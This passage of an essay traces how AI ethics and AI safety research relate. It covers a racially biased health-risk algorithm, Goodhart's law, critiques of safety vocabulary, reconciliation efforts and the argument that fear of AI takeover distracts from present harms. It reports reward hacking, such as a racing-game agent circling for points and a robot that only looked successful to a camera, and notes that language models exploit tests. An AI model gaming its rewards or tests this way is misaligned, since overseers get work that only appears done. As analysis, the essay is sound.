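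### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointment slots. Senator Wyden (2024) named the tool's developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

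Outside researchers usually see only an algorithm's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues, working with a large academic hospital, also had its inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been equally sick if the score measured need equally well for both groups.

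Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the discrepancy to unequal spending. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated their illness.

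The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own that differed only in what each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs here are those from emergency visits and hospitalizations. The table describes the patients each algorithm put at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
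|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three look like reasonable tools, but the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The paper's most quoted figure, that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that measured the size of the gap, not from any of these algorithms. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally sick.

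The evidence for the repair comes from the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company switched to a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the disparity, since Black patients made up 19.2 percent of the people actually enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

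New York regulators reacted quickly, telling Optum in October 2019 to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In August 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospitals and health systems about their commercial decision tools, according to the law firm Jones Day's *California Attorney General Initiates Novel Investigation Into Potential Health Care Algorithm Bias* (2022). The problem has also become easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that identified the least biased target in this case using the records of only 1,024 patients.

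Even so, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He didn't say why, but the lack of a better prediction target can't be the whole explanation, because his group had published one in 2019. In his December 2025 testimony, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, he was still urging regulators to check whether a medical AI predicts what it is supposed to predict (Obermeyer, 2025).

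In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer explained the bias in almost the same way Shane explains her tower. He told the senators that "AI is extremely literal", that it predicts a specific variable in a specific dataset, and that no dataset has a variable called "future health needs". He also spoke of the need to "re-align AI with our society's goals". Obermeyer, who co-wrote a well-known study of racial bias, thus used both the literalness claim and the language of alignment to describe that bias.

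### The boat that didn't finish the race

The standard example on the safety side comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training an AI agent to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal.

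The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. V was finishing the race and P was the score. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy is best. Circling the lagoon was the better strategy under the reward OpenAI had set, so more training on that reward would not have sent the boat back to the course. Current language models can exploit their tests in a similar way.

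The gap between P and V had different causes in the boat and the health algorithm. Because Black patients had unequal access to care, medical spending was a poor measure of their needs before anyone wrote the algorithm. The game's score was a fair measure of racing as long as players were trying to win, but it stopped being one when a program searched for the highest score by any route. The boat's failure is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the law with a cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach. If its owner rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

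A model that forecasts spending doesn't look for ways to raise it. Greater capability therefore worsens the boat's problem but only sometimes worsens the clinic's. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's group had released, and trained two models to predict future spending. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the care program, the 128-input model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients.

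Their explanation is easier to follow with arrests, which often stand in for crime. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Offenses there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested. A model that knows the address will predict arrests better and crime worse. An input can do this when, given the model's other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. This is close to what AI safety researchers fear, because the model gets worse at its intended task as it gets better at its stated one.

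The proposed repairs are similar too. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a robot mostly on an easy-to-measure signal, such as whether it can see any dirt, with occasional thorough evaluations by a person. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that when measuring the true outcome for everyone is impractical, developers should measure it for a small group to check the model.

### Biases that a better target leaves in place

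The health algorithm is an unusually good example for anyone who wants to unite the two fields. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* says that its main fault was a mismatch between target and proxy, rather than model bias in the conventional sense. Other biased systems fit this explanation less well.

Some systems become biased by copying people accurately. Obermeyer told the Senate about AI products that insurers use to deny claims. If human reviewers have unjustly denied the claims of underserved patients, a system that learns from their decisions will go on doing it at scale. The old decisions could be called P and fair decisions V, but the usual cure for literalness, imitating people, would reproduce the unfairness. OpenAI's first suggestion for the boat was to have the agent imitate human players, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race.

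Bias can also come from an algorithm's inputs, even when its target is sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk score that relied on family history of disease, which medical records capture less well for Black patients. The version that ignored race underestimated Black patients' risk, and including race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues got a fairer result by leaving demographic information out, so neither including race nor excluding it is a general remedy.

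A harder problem is that the proxy argument refers to what "people want" as if they all wanted the same thing. *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on governing medical AI, points out that someone had to decide whether a care program should mainly cut costs or widen access. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost as the proxy reasonable in one respect, because saving money was part of the program's purpose. For an insurer that cares only about total spending, P and V are nearly the same, so the algorithm has hardly failed. A patient in group B would disagree, but she would be objecting to the insurer's goal rather than to how the developer translated it into code.

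Some systems should not be built. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that more accurate predictive policing wouldn't solve many of the ethical problems of the criminal legal system, and could hide structural ones, such as police officers not living in the neighborhoods they patrol. They think developers should be wary when ethnicity or another demographic trait influences nearly every piece of information a model would use. Even a useful system with a good target can leave people out. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* notes that an algorithm could allocate places in care programs equally and enrollment could still be unequal, because enrollment depends on whether patients trust the program, speak its language and can find their way through the system.

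### Raji and Dobbe's test of the safety vocabulary

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* tried to move the safety debate from superintelligence to problems that researchers could study in the machine learning systems of 2016. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had some task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The health algorithm seems to fit this definition, at least if its designers wanted to find the neediest patients. But Amodei and colleagues treat fairness as a separate subject, and they strongly support work on it but leave it to others. Their definition would have let them group biased algorithms with other accidents that have the same cause.

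Deborah Raji, who later led the study of AI functionality, and Roel Dobbe asked how well this vocabulary described real accidents. They worked at the AI Now Institute in New York and presented their paper at a workshop in 2020, according to the reference list of Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It became more widely available as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). They chose three of the five problems and looked for real cases that matched each description.

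| Problem in Amodei and colleagues | What could go wrong with an office-cleaning robot | Main cases in Raji and Dobbe |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is faster | Netflix subscribers' private records |
| Reward hacking | It disables its vision so that it sees no mess | None |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every item it might throw away | IBM Watson in cancer care |
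| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Uber and Tesla cars on public roads |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor | None |

Safe exploration, which means learning without doing damage along the way, describes Uber's situation well in March 2018, when one of its experimental self-driving cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the person at the wheel was looking at a phone. Safety researchers had a term for that too, "absent supervision". But US accident investigators found that Uber managers could supervise drivers by reviewing their behavior afterward and "rarely did so". The investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

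Raji and Dobbe's Tesla case is the 2016 crash that Shane used in her talk. The investigators wanted to know why the driver didn't step in. He could have overridden Autopilot at any time, so the car had what safety researchers call "safe interruptibility". As in the other crash, a safety feature existed but people didn't use it. The driver had come to rely on the system without understanding its limits, and the car didn't check well enough whether he was paying attention.

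Raji and Dobbe's side-effects case began with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. The harm came from the company's decision to trade its customers' privacy for accuracy, not from an AI agent's actions, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised without a law protecting video records. They add harms that come from building AI, such as collecting millions of faces to train facial recognition, underpaying the people who label data, and using large amounts of energy. Few of these harms are well described as accidents, because a company can foresee them and go ahead.

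Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too many resources to check often. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a Watson tool for recommending cancer treatment. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained Watson on official guidelines and journal articles instead. The safety vocabulary fits this proxy problem well. The advice was often too general to help, and the program ended without doctors trusting the tool enough to use it on actual patients. However, Raji and Dobbe suggest accepting that machine learning suits some tasks, such as finding patterns in genetic data, and is unsafe for others. They do not recommend a better proxy.

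They took the other field's ideas seriously enough to try them out, and concluded that the existing vocabulary captured a range of real problems but needed a "socio-technical" extension, treating the software, its users and the organizations around it as a single system. They wanted researchers to study mistakes in everyday engineering, derive safety problems from real cases instead of theory, and give affected communities a meaningful way to object.

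Raji and Dobbe's short workshop paper covers only a handful of cases, too few to support its statement that the reported causes are "hardly ever" technical malfunctions. Both cars did malfunction, even if better supervision might have prevented the deaths. The paper also skips reward hacking, the problem closest to the literalness claim, so it offers little evidence about whether that claim applies to real products. It does show that an investigator who looks no further than the objective can miss the cause of a death. Dobbe hasn't changed his mind, judging by the title of his response to an international report on AI safety, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

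### Can the objective include society?

A safety researcher can reply that an objective can cover social context. Amodei and colleagues had already described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding "negative externalities", or harms to others. Ideally, they wrote, a system would understand everyone its actions affect and avoid harming their interests. On this view, somebody left the subscribers' privacy and the patients' unmet needs out of the objective and could add them. The field has also widened since 2016. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that later safety work includes monitoring and systemic effects.

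The reply works for the health algorithm, where a new target removed most of the measured bias. It works less well as a general answer, partly for a mathematical reason. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if doing better on it can never mean doing worse on the true goal. If a system may choose any strategy, including ones that involve chance, a proxy can be unhackable only in trivial cases, where either the proxy or the true goal gives every outcome the same value. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the range of strategies is limited. An objective with added social context is still a proxy, though it may be a much better one.

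A second difficulty is deciding how much weight to give need. Suppose the clinic replaces predicted spending with a mixture, as the manufacturer did. It gives weight *w* to need, valued at 100 per unit for everyone, and the rest of the weight to spending. A patient from group A still gets in at a need of 8, and a patient from B gets in at 800 ÷ (70 + 30*w*), which is 11.4 if *w* is zero, 9.4 if *w* is one half, and 8 if *w* is one. The formula doesn't determine which of these policies the clinic should adopt. An insurer and a patient from B would probably choose different weights, and normally only the insurer gets to choose. AI ethics researchers who ask about power are asking about that choice, and accepting the whole proxy argument doesn't answer their question.

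Other failures don't come from the objective. Even if Uber had given its car a perfect description of what pedestrians value, its managers would still have neglected to check on the drivers. Many AI safety researchers would agree that this problem calls for rules and inspections rather than a better reward function. The proxy argument gives the two communities a common way to find and measure one type of error, but they would need other grounds for agreeing on rules.

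## Who used the idea to bring the two communities together, and how far did they get?

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), a popular book, was the most ambitious attempt to unite AI ethics and AI safety. It treated a biased parole score and a dangerous superhuman machine as versions of the same problem of getting machines to do what people want. Academics who hoped to reconcile the two communities mostly looked for other common ground, such as concern for society or support for the same laws. An international association with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name has also existed since late 2024.

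### Brian Christian's one project

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, interviewed Christian for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems. He told them that when he began full-time work on his book in 2016, Nick Bostrom had already warned of existential risk in *Superintelligence*, and Cathy O'Neil had separately warned of ethical problems in machine learning in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. That summer, Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the news organization ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Christian saw the two communities "colliding" and wanted to describe what researchers were doing about both sets of warnings.

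About a third of the book deals with present-day problems, including racial bias, résumé screening and stereotypes in language models. The rest moves on to reinforcement learning and machines that imitate people or infer what they want. One of Christian's favorite examples is a program that Danish researchers trained in the 1990s to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Rewarding it only on arrival would have given it no guidance until it got there by chance, so the researchers also rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in fast circles, collecting points during the half of each lap that took it toward the destination and losing nothing during the other half. An equal penalty for moving away would have made each lap worth zero.

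Christian sees the same gap between what people tell a program to do and what they intend when someone goes to jail because a program learned from the wrong data. He told Wiblin and Harris that the problem affects parole formulas with six adjustable numbers as well as language models with 100 billion.

The framing helps connect the two parts of the book. When Robert Wiblin asked whether Christian worried about AI that deliberately hides how intelligent it is, Christian quoted an adage, "Never presume malice when incompetence will do." He described a robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain point but put it where it only looked right from the camera's angle. Christian thought the robot wasn't trying to trick anyone, because nobody had given it examples that separated being in the right place from looking that way. He expected a "long slog" through failures like this before deception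 became a serious worry, though he thought it would. The same explanation could cover a résumé sorter that learns to reject women, since that doesn't require malice either.

Christian interviewed about 100 people for the book. He recalled that about half the people he talked to agreed with his hunch that AI ethics and AI safety were "part of the same project" and half disagreed, and he called the idea "pretty polarising". By Christian's account, Dario Amodei was among those who agreed, and said early on that people underappreciated how closely the problems were related, even at a technical level. That view went further than *Concrete Problems*, which had set fairness aside.

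The even split is Christian's recollection of his conversations, not the result of a survey, and he doesn't say which community the doubters belonged to. He also says he was not very motivated to interview people who thought human-level AI was a century away, and leaving them out probably raised the share who agreed. Even among the people he chose to interview, the idea of a single project was contentious. Disagreement about whether two research agendas are one is much milder than hostility, though, and by 2021 Christian believed that more people had come over to his view than had left it. He mentioned a growing number of papers written jointly by safety and fairness researchers, although publication records would be a better test of that than his impression.

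Christian deliberately put the chapters on bias first, as "an on-ramp" for readers who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of machines with general intelligence. Once those readers had seen what was already happening, they could imagine "that sort of thing but worse". This is good teaching, but it uses present harms to support an argument about the future. The 80,000 Hours interview focused even more on the future. Wiblin had prepared questions about the first third of the book, but time was short and he dropped them because he thought his listeners might already know those issues from the news.

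Wiblin also found a weak point in the idea of a single project. Christian had described climate change and inequality as alignment problems, because societies maximize stand-ins such as GDP or quarterly profits and neglect what these leave out. Wiblin replied that people have known about this for ages. He thought the damage continues because particular groups benefit from it, while the majority loses the political fight or can't coordinate. Christian said that was "totally fair". The same objection applies to the insurer that is content with a biased algorithm. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on people and machines with conflicting values, but he ran out of time and space when the book was already 18 months late.

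### How readers responded

Christian's *The Alignment Problem* won an award for science communication from the US National Academies, and prominent people on both sides endorsed it. O'Neil wrote that it "masterfully surveys the 'AI fairness' community" and many of its quandaries and limitations. In another blurb, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, praised the book for exploring the road humanity has taken to create "a successor for itself". Blurbs are advertising, but these two show that people with very different worries were willing to recommend the same book, though each could admire it for the part closest to their own interests.

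Some readers on the safety side changed their minds. In an online discussion among effective altruists about the supposed conflict, one reader said the book had made it clear that everything belonged to one problem area. On LessWrong, the reviewer in *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* started the book "with an ax to grind" but kept noticing omissions that Christian then addressed a few pages later. When a commenter asked about the ax, the reviewer said they had expected vague, abstract arguments but found ideas that had passed practical tests. The book had changed the reviewer's opinion of AI safety more than their opinion of AI ethics.

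The reviewer did take the chapters on fairness seriously, and gave an example of a problem with no technical solution. Suppose Black and White people smoke marijuana equally often, but police arrest Black smokers seven times as often. If every arrest carries the same penalty, Black smokers are punished seven times as much per use. To make the penalty per use equal, a court would have to punish a White person seven times as harshly for the same arrest. Even if a machine interpreted its instructions perfectly, somebody would still have to choose between equal penalties per arrest and equal penalties per use, or change how the police make arrests.

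The reviewer then called replacing racist human judges with racist algorithms "a giant step forward", because people can at least debug an algorithm. Many AI ethics researchers would object that outsiders can rarely inspect commercial algorithms, as the history of the health algorithm shows.

The comments under the review became an argument about a 2015 incident in which Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas. One commenter complained that journalists had ignored the same software labeling White people as dogs and seals. Another thought the evidence for this was thin, and the exchange grew into accusations about activists and the press, including press coverage of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. A third commenter argued, as AI ethics researchers often do, that the label was so offensive because of a long history of racism, which no system could learn from labeled photographs.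 Christian's book had persuaded people interested in AI safety to read and talk about bias, but some of them remained hostile to the people who campaign against it.

### Reconciliation on other grounds

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published two years before Christian's book, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed redrawing the line between the two sides. He called them "presentists" and "futurists", and took a 2016 *New York Times* article by the researcher Kate Crawford as typical of the presentists. Crawford had written that "hand-wringing" about superintelligence was a distraction from real problems such as discrimination.

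Baum noticed that the two sides partly share an ethical principle. Opponents of racial bias believe that all people count equally. Many futurists believe this too, extend it to people who aren't born yet, and conclude that the long-term future matters most because it may contain far more people. People who start from the same principle can therefore either fight racial bias or set it aside to focus on the long-term future.

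Baum proposed that everyone who develops AI for the benefit of society should unite as "societalists" against "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists could encourage more AI researchers to care about social effects, work on technical problems that matter for any AI, and support policies that would remain useful as the technology changed. For the technical work, Baum cited *Concrete Problems* and a 2016 interview in which Amodei described its problems as relevant to both present and future AI. Only this part of the plan has much to do with how AI goes wrong, and the rest would work just as well if AI were brilliant or malicious.

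To show how this would sound, Baum rewrote Crawford's passage so that the distraction was "intellectual triumphalism" about AI instead of fear of superintelligence. The new version is more conciliatory, but it drops her complaint that the fear itself was diverting attention. Baum also hoped that some people concerned with present harms would come to care about the long term, and that social norms formed around today's AI would carry over to more advanced systems. The second hope was tested in 2023, with poor results, when the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter and many people who worked on AI policy criticized it instead of supporting it.

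Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about the distant future should pay attention to present issues, because today's research, policies and collaborations could affect what happens later. People working on present issues could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Each group could benefit without accepting the other's view of why AI is dangerous.

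Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to clarify the disagreement more than to end it. They asked researchers to state their assumptions, find out why others have different priorities, and debate those differences at conferences and in journals. They suspected that a tension between working on well-understood harms and working on potentially extreme ones might be central to the divide. Their proposals don't rely on describing AI as dumb rather than evil, and could even expose the disagreement about AI's future power that this description can hide.

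Stix and Maas (2021) argued that the two communities should cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrowed a principle from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave aside their reasons. It suits disagreements that nobody is likely to resolve soon but that block something urgent, and Stix and Maas credit it with helping make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI policy, for instance, both communities could study when laboratories adopt responsible practices and when they cut corners.

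They warned that if the two communities fight in public, policymakers may start to treat them as rival interest groups. As evidence, they compared nanotechnology with genetic engineering. A public dispute in 2003 left nanotechnology with a crude public image, while genetic engineering researchers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards. But they chose these cases to illustrate the benefits of unity, and the fields differed in other ways that could explain the outcomes.

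Stix and Maas also listed possible reasons why the communities had diverged. One was disagreement over whether the failures of existing AI are small-scale previews of what could go wrong with advanced AI. Christian's book depends on the view that they are. If people disagree about this, more stories about boats and bicycles going in circles won't necessarily bring them together. An agreement on policy avoids the problem, because a legislator can support audits of AI systems without settling that question.

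Some of these ideas had led to meetings by 2023. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists informal sessions held that year alongside the FAccT conference and a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a workshop at Stanford on "sociotechnical" safety. The essay's main argument, borrowed from political science, is that when people sort themselves into two camps, each camp loses the members who could have explained it to the other, and conflict becomes more likely to escalate. The common ground it identifies includes distrust of technology companies and a wish to address the causes of harm, including competitive pressure and weak accountability.

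These sessions put people from both communities in the same room, but there is little evidence of what came out of them. The essay thanks contributors from both sides without naming them because the topic was so sensitive. It also mentions critics who reject any attempt to bridge the two communities. Others in AI ethics would accept such an attempt if AI safety researchers admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. That condition has nothing to do with how AI fails.

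### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) gives the two communities a more permanent forum than a workshop. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance and IASEAI affiliate, it became a nonprofit in November 2024 and now has more than 2,000 members. It aims to develop provably safe and ethical AI and to win enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation. Its president, Stuart Russell, is one of the best-known popularizers of the King Midas story, and the association tries to include both sides. This suggests that people can use the framing and still work to bring the communities together, though it doesn't show that the framing persuaded anyone to join.

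The association held its first conference on February 6 and 7, 2025, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, which announced the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz as speakers. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* reports that Russell opened by warning that humanity is about to board an airplane that has to stay in the air forever, without any safety standards. It found the same urgency in speakers as different as Hinton, Anca Dragan of DeepMind, and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who criticized Russell). ICT4Peace, which took part, also mentions Crawford in its account. Nine years after she called fear of superintelligence a distraction, Crawford was on the program of a conference led by people who fear it. Her presence is good evidence that the two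 sides can share an event, but it doesn't mean she changed her mind.

According to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), the conference also produced a common ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, just before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. This is closer to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind than to Christian's single project, because people can sign a list of demands for different reasons.

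The second conference was held at UNESCO House in Paris from February 24 to 26, 2026, as Werner (2026) notes in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* describes calls for international "red lines" to keep AI development consistent with human rights and safety. The program also included a panel on human values and social norms, with speakers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the human rights group WITNESS, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

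The list of speakers isn't enough to show whether this panel involved real exchange or only what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence. The association has brought people together and given them a platform, and the call to action shows some agreement on policy. There is much less evidence that it has produced a shared account of how AI goes wrong.

Much of the association's funding also comes from one side of the divide. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists another of $1.95 million. The institute also published the pause letter, so AI ethics researchers who objected to the letter would be joining an association funded partly by their opponents in that dispute.

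## How did "AI is dumb" become an argument against worrying about catastrophe?

When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, some AI ethics researchers had been calling fear of superintelligence a distraction for seven years. Several critics supported this charge by pointing out that many AI products don't work, and concluded that people who warn of an AI takeover are repeating the industry's own advertising. If describing AI as dumb did divide AI ethics and AI safety, this is most likely how it happened.

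Few critics set out the whole argument, but it has five steps:

1. Many of the AI systems that companies sell don't do what the companies say they do.
2. An AI could take over only if it worked extremely well.
3. A takeover is therefore too remote to deserve much concern.
4. People who warn of a takeover exaggerate what AI can do, which helps the companies that sell it.
5. Their warnings draw attention, money and lawmaking away from people whom AI is already harming.

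The last step, the distraction argument, does not depend on the first three. Whether a fear is realistic does not determine whether it crowds out other concerns, so someone who relies only on this argument can still believe that AI is very capable.

### Two versions from 2016

In the June 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford complained about "hand-wringing" over superintelligence, partly because of the resources it drew. She wrote that warnings about the singularity, the point when machines become smarter than humans, had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Meanwhile, developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorize people and choose which advertisements they see.

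That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, published a comment in *Nature* called *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Both had helped organize a series of White House workshops on AI. They quoted Domingos's line about stupid computers as a summary of the real problem, and argued that thought experiments about superintelligence and driverless cars had dominated public debate. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, but nobody had agreed on how to measure its lasting effects.

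Crawford and Calo also criticized AI researchers who did not fear superintelligence. Many of them dismissed the singularity because the field was too young, yet supported using relatively untested systems in social institutions. The field's youth might also be a reason not to use AI to advise judges.

Crawford and Calo gave the example of a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending asthma patients home, even though asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the hospital guidelines and insurance policies behind such data, and asked funders to pay for much more of this work.

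That proposal makes as much sense for a brilliant AI as for a stupid one. Crawford had also made the distraction argument four months before she and Calo quoted Domingos, so his joke may have supported a view she already held. But his book was already out when she made that argument, and she could have read it.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the indifference claim itself in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb the same month. He compared the AI that safety advocates fear to a genie that is neither stupid nor malicious but takes every wish too literally. He didn't believe in such an AI. Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, he said, so a machine much smarter than people might not be able to persuade them either. He also thought that a complex mind would have complex motives, and that a machine built to make paper clips would be more likely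 to write poems about them than to destroy the universe.

Some of his objections were about the AI of 2016. He said it succeeded by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", and he saw nothing in such a network that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. Other objections were about engineers. He said "We can't build anything right", not even a secure webcam, so nobody should expect a flawless code of ethics for a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to rely on such a code, but it is also a reason to worry, because the same engineers might build the superintelligence anyway.

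Later in the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion, said it flatters rich men who think they are Batman, and complained that it encourages companies to collect more data. He thought the pressing ethical questions were about how people can use machine learning to exploit each other.

In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still promoting the talk, including Cegłowski's remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". He had qualified the claim with "given our current technology", and researchers now test models for dangerous behavior.

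### An AI with no urge to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a case against fearing AI that didn't depend on AI being weak. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

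Zador and LeCun thus accept something close to the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski rejected. But their conclusion doesn't follow from it. Russell's coffee robot would resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, a possibility they don't discuss.

They do make the distraction argument, writing that worry about the *Terminator* scenario "distracts us from the very real risks of AI". The risks they list include weapons, unemployment and growing inequality, but not biased algorithms. Critics of AI safety could therefore make the distraction argument without sharing the priorities of AI ethics.

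### Parrots and products that don't work

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the incapacity claim its best-known image. A stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argued that language models don't understand language, because they learn from its form and never have access to its meaning. Google's model BERT had set records on tests of understanding, but researchers who removed accidental clues from the test questions showed that such models had been relying on those clues.

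A "stochastic parrot" is dangerous partly because it writes fluently. People look for an intention behind fluent text, so they may trust a model that has none. For example, researchers studying extremism asked GPT-3 who led a Russian mercenary group, and it produced a long, detailed biography. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also expected models to repeat and amplify the stereotypes in their training data. Both problems can occur in a model that is good at producing text.

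They also worried that getting language models to beat these tests took researchers' time away from other approaches. This resembles the distraction argument, but the complaint was about research on language technology, not AI safety.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues used the claim that AI is incapable against AI safety. They called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", because people who hold it take for granted that AI works. They borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. To show the reality behind the hype, they cited examples such as a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority, which went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent.

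They made much the same complaint about AI ethics. Fairness researchers often try to balance fairness against accuracy, which assumes that the system is accurate before anyone makes it fairer. Audits of hiring software tend to check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 percent of men, it should select at least 40 percent of women. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would normally pass, and the audits rarely test whether the software can identify good employees.

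Raji and colleagues were therefore criticizing people in both communities for taking vendors at their word. AI safety researchers could accept the criticism without giving up their concern about the future. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints their list of ways AI products fail, in a section on malfunctions.

### From weak machines to powerful people

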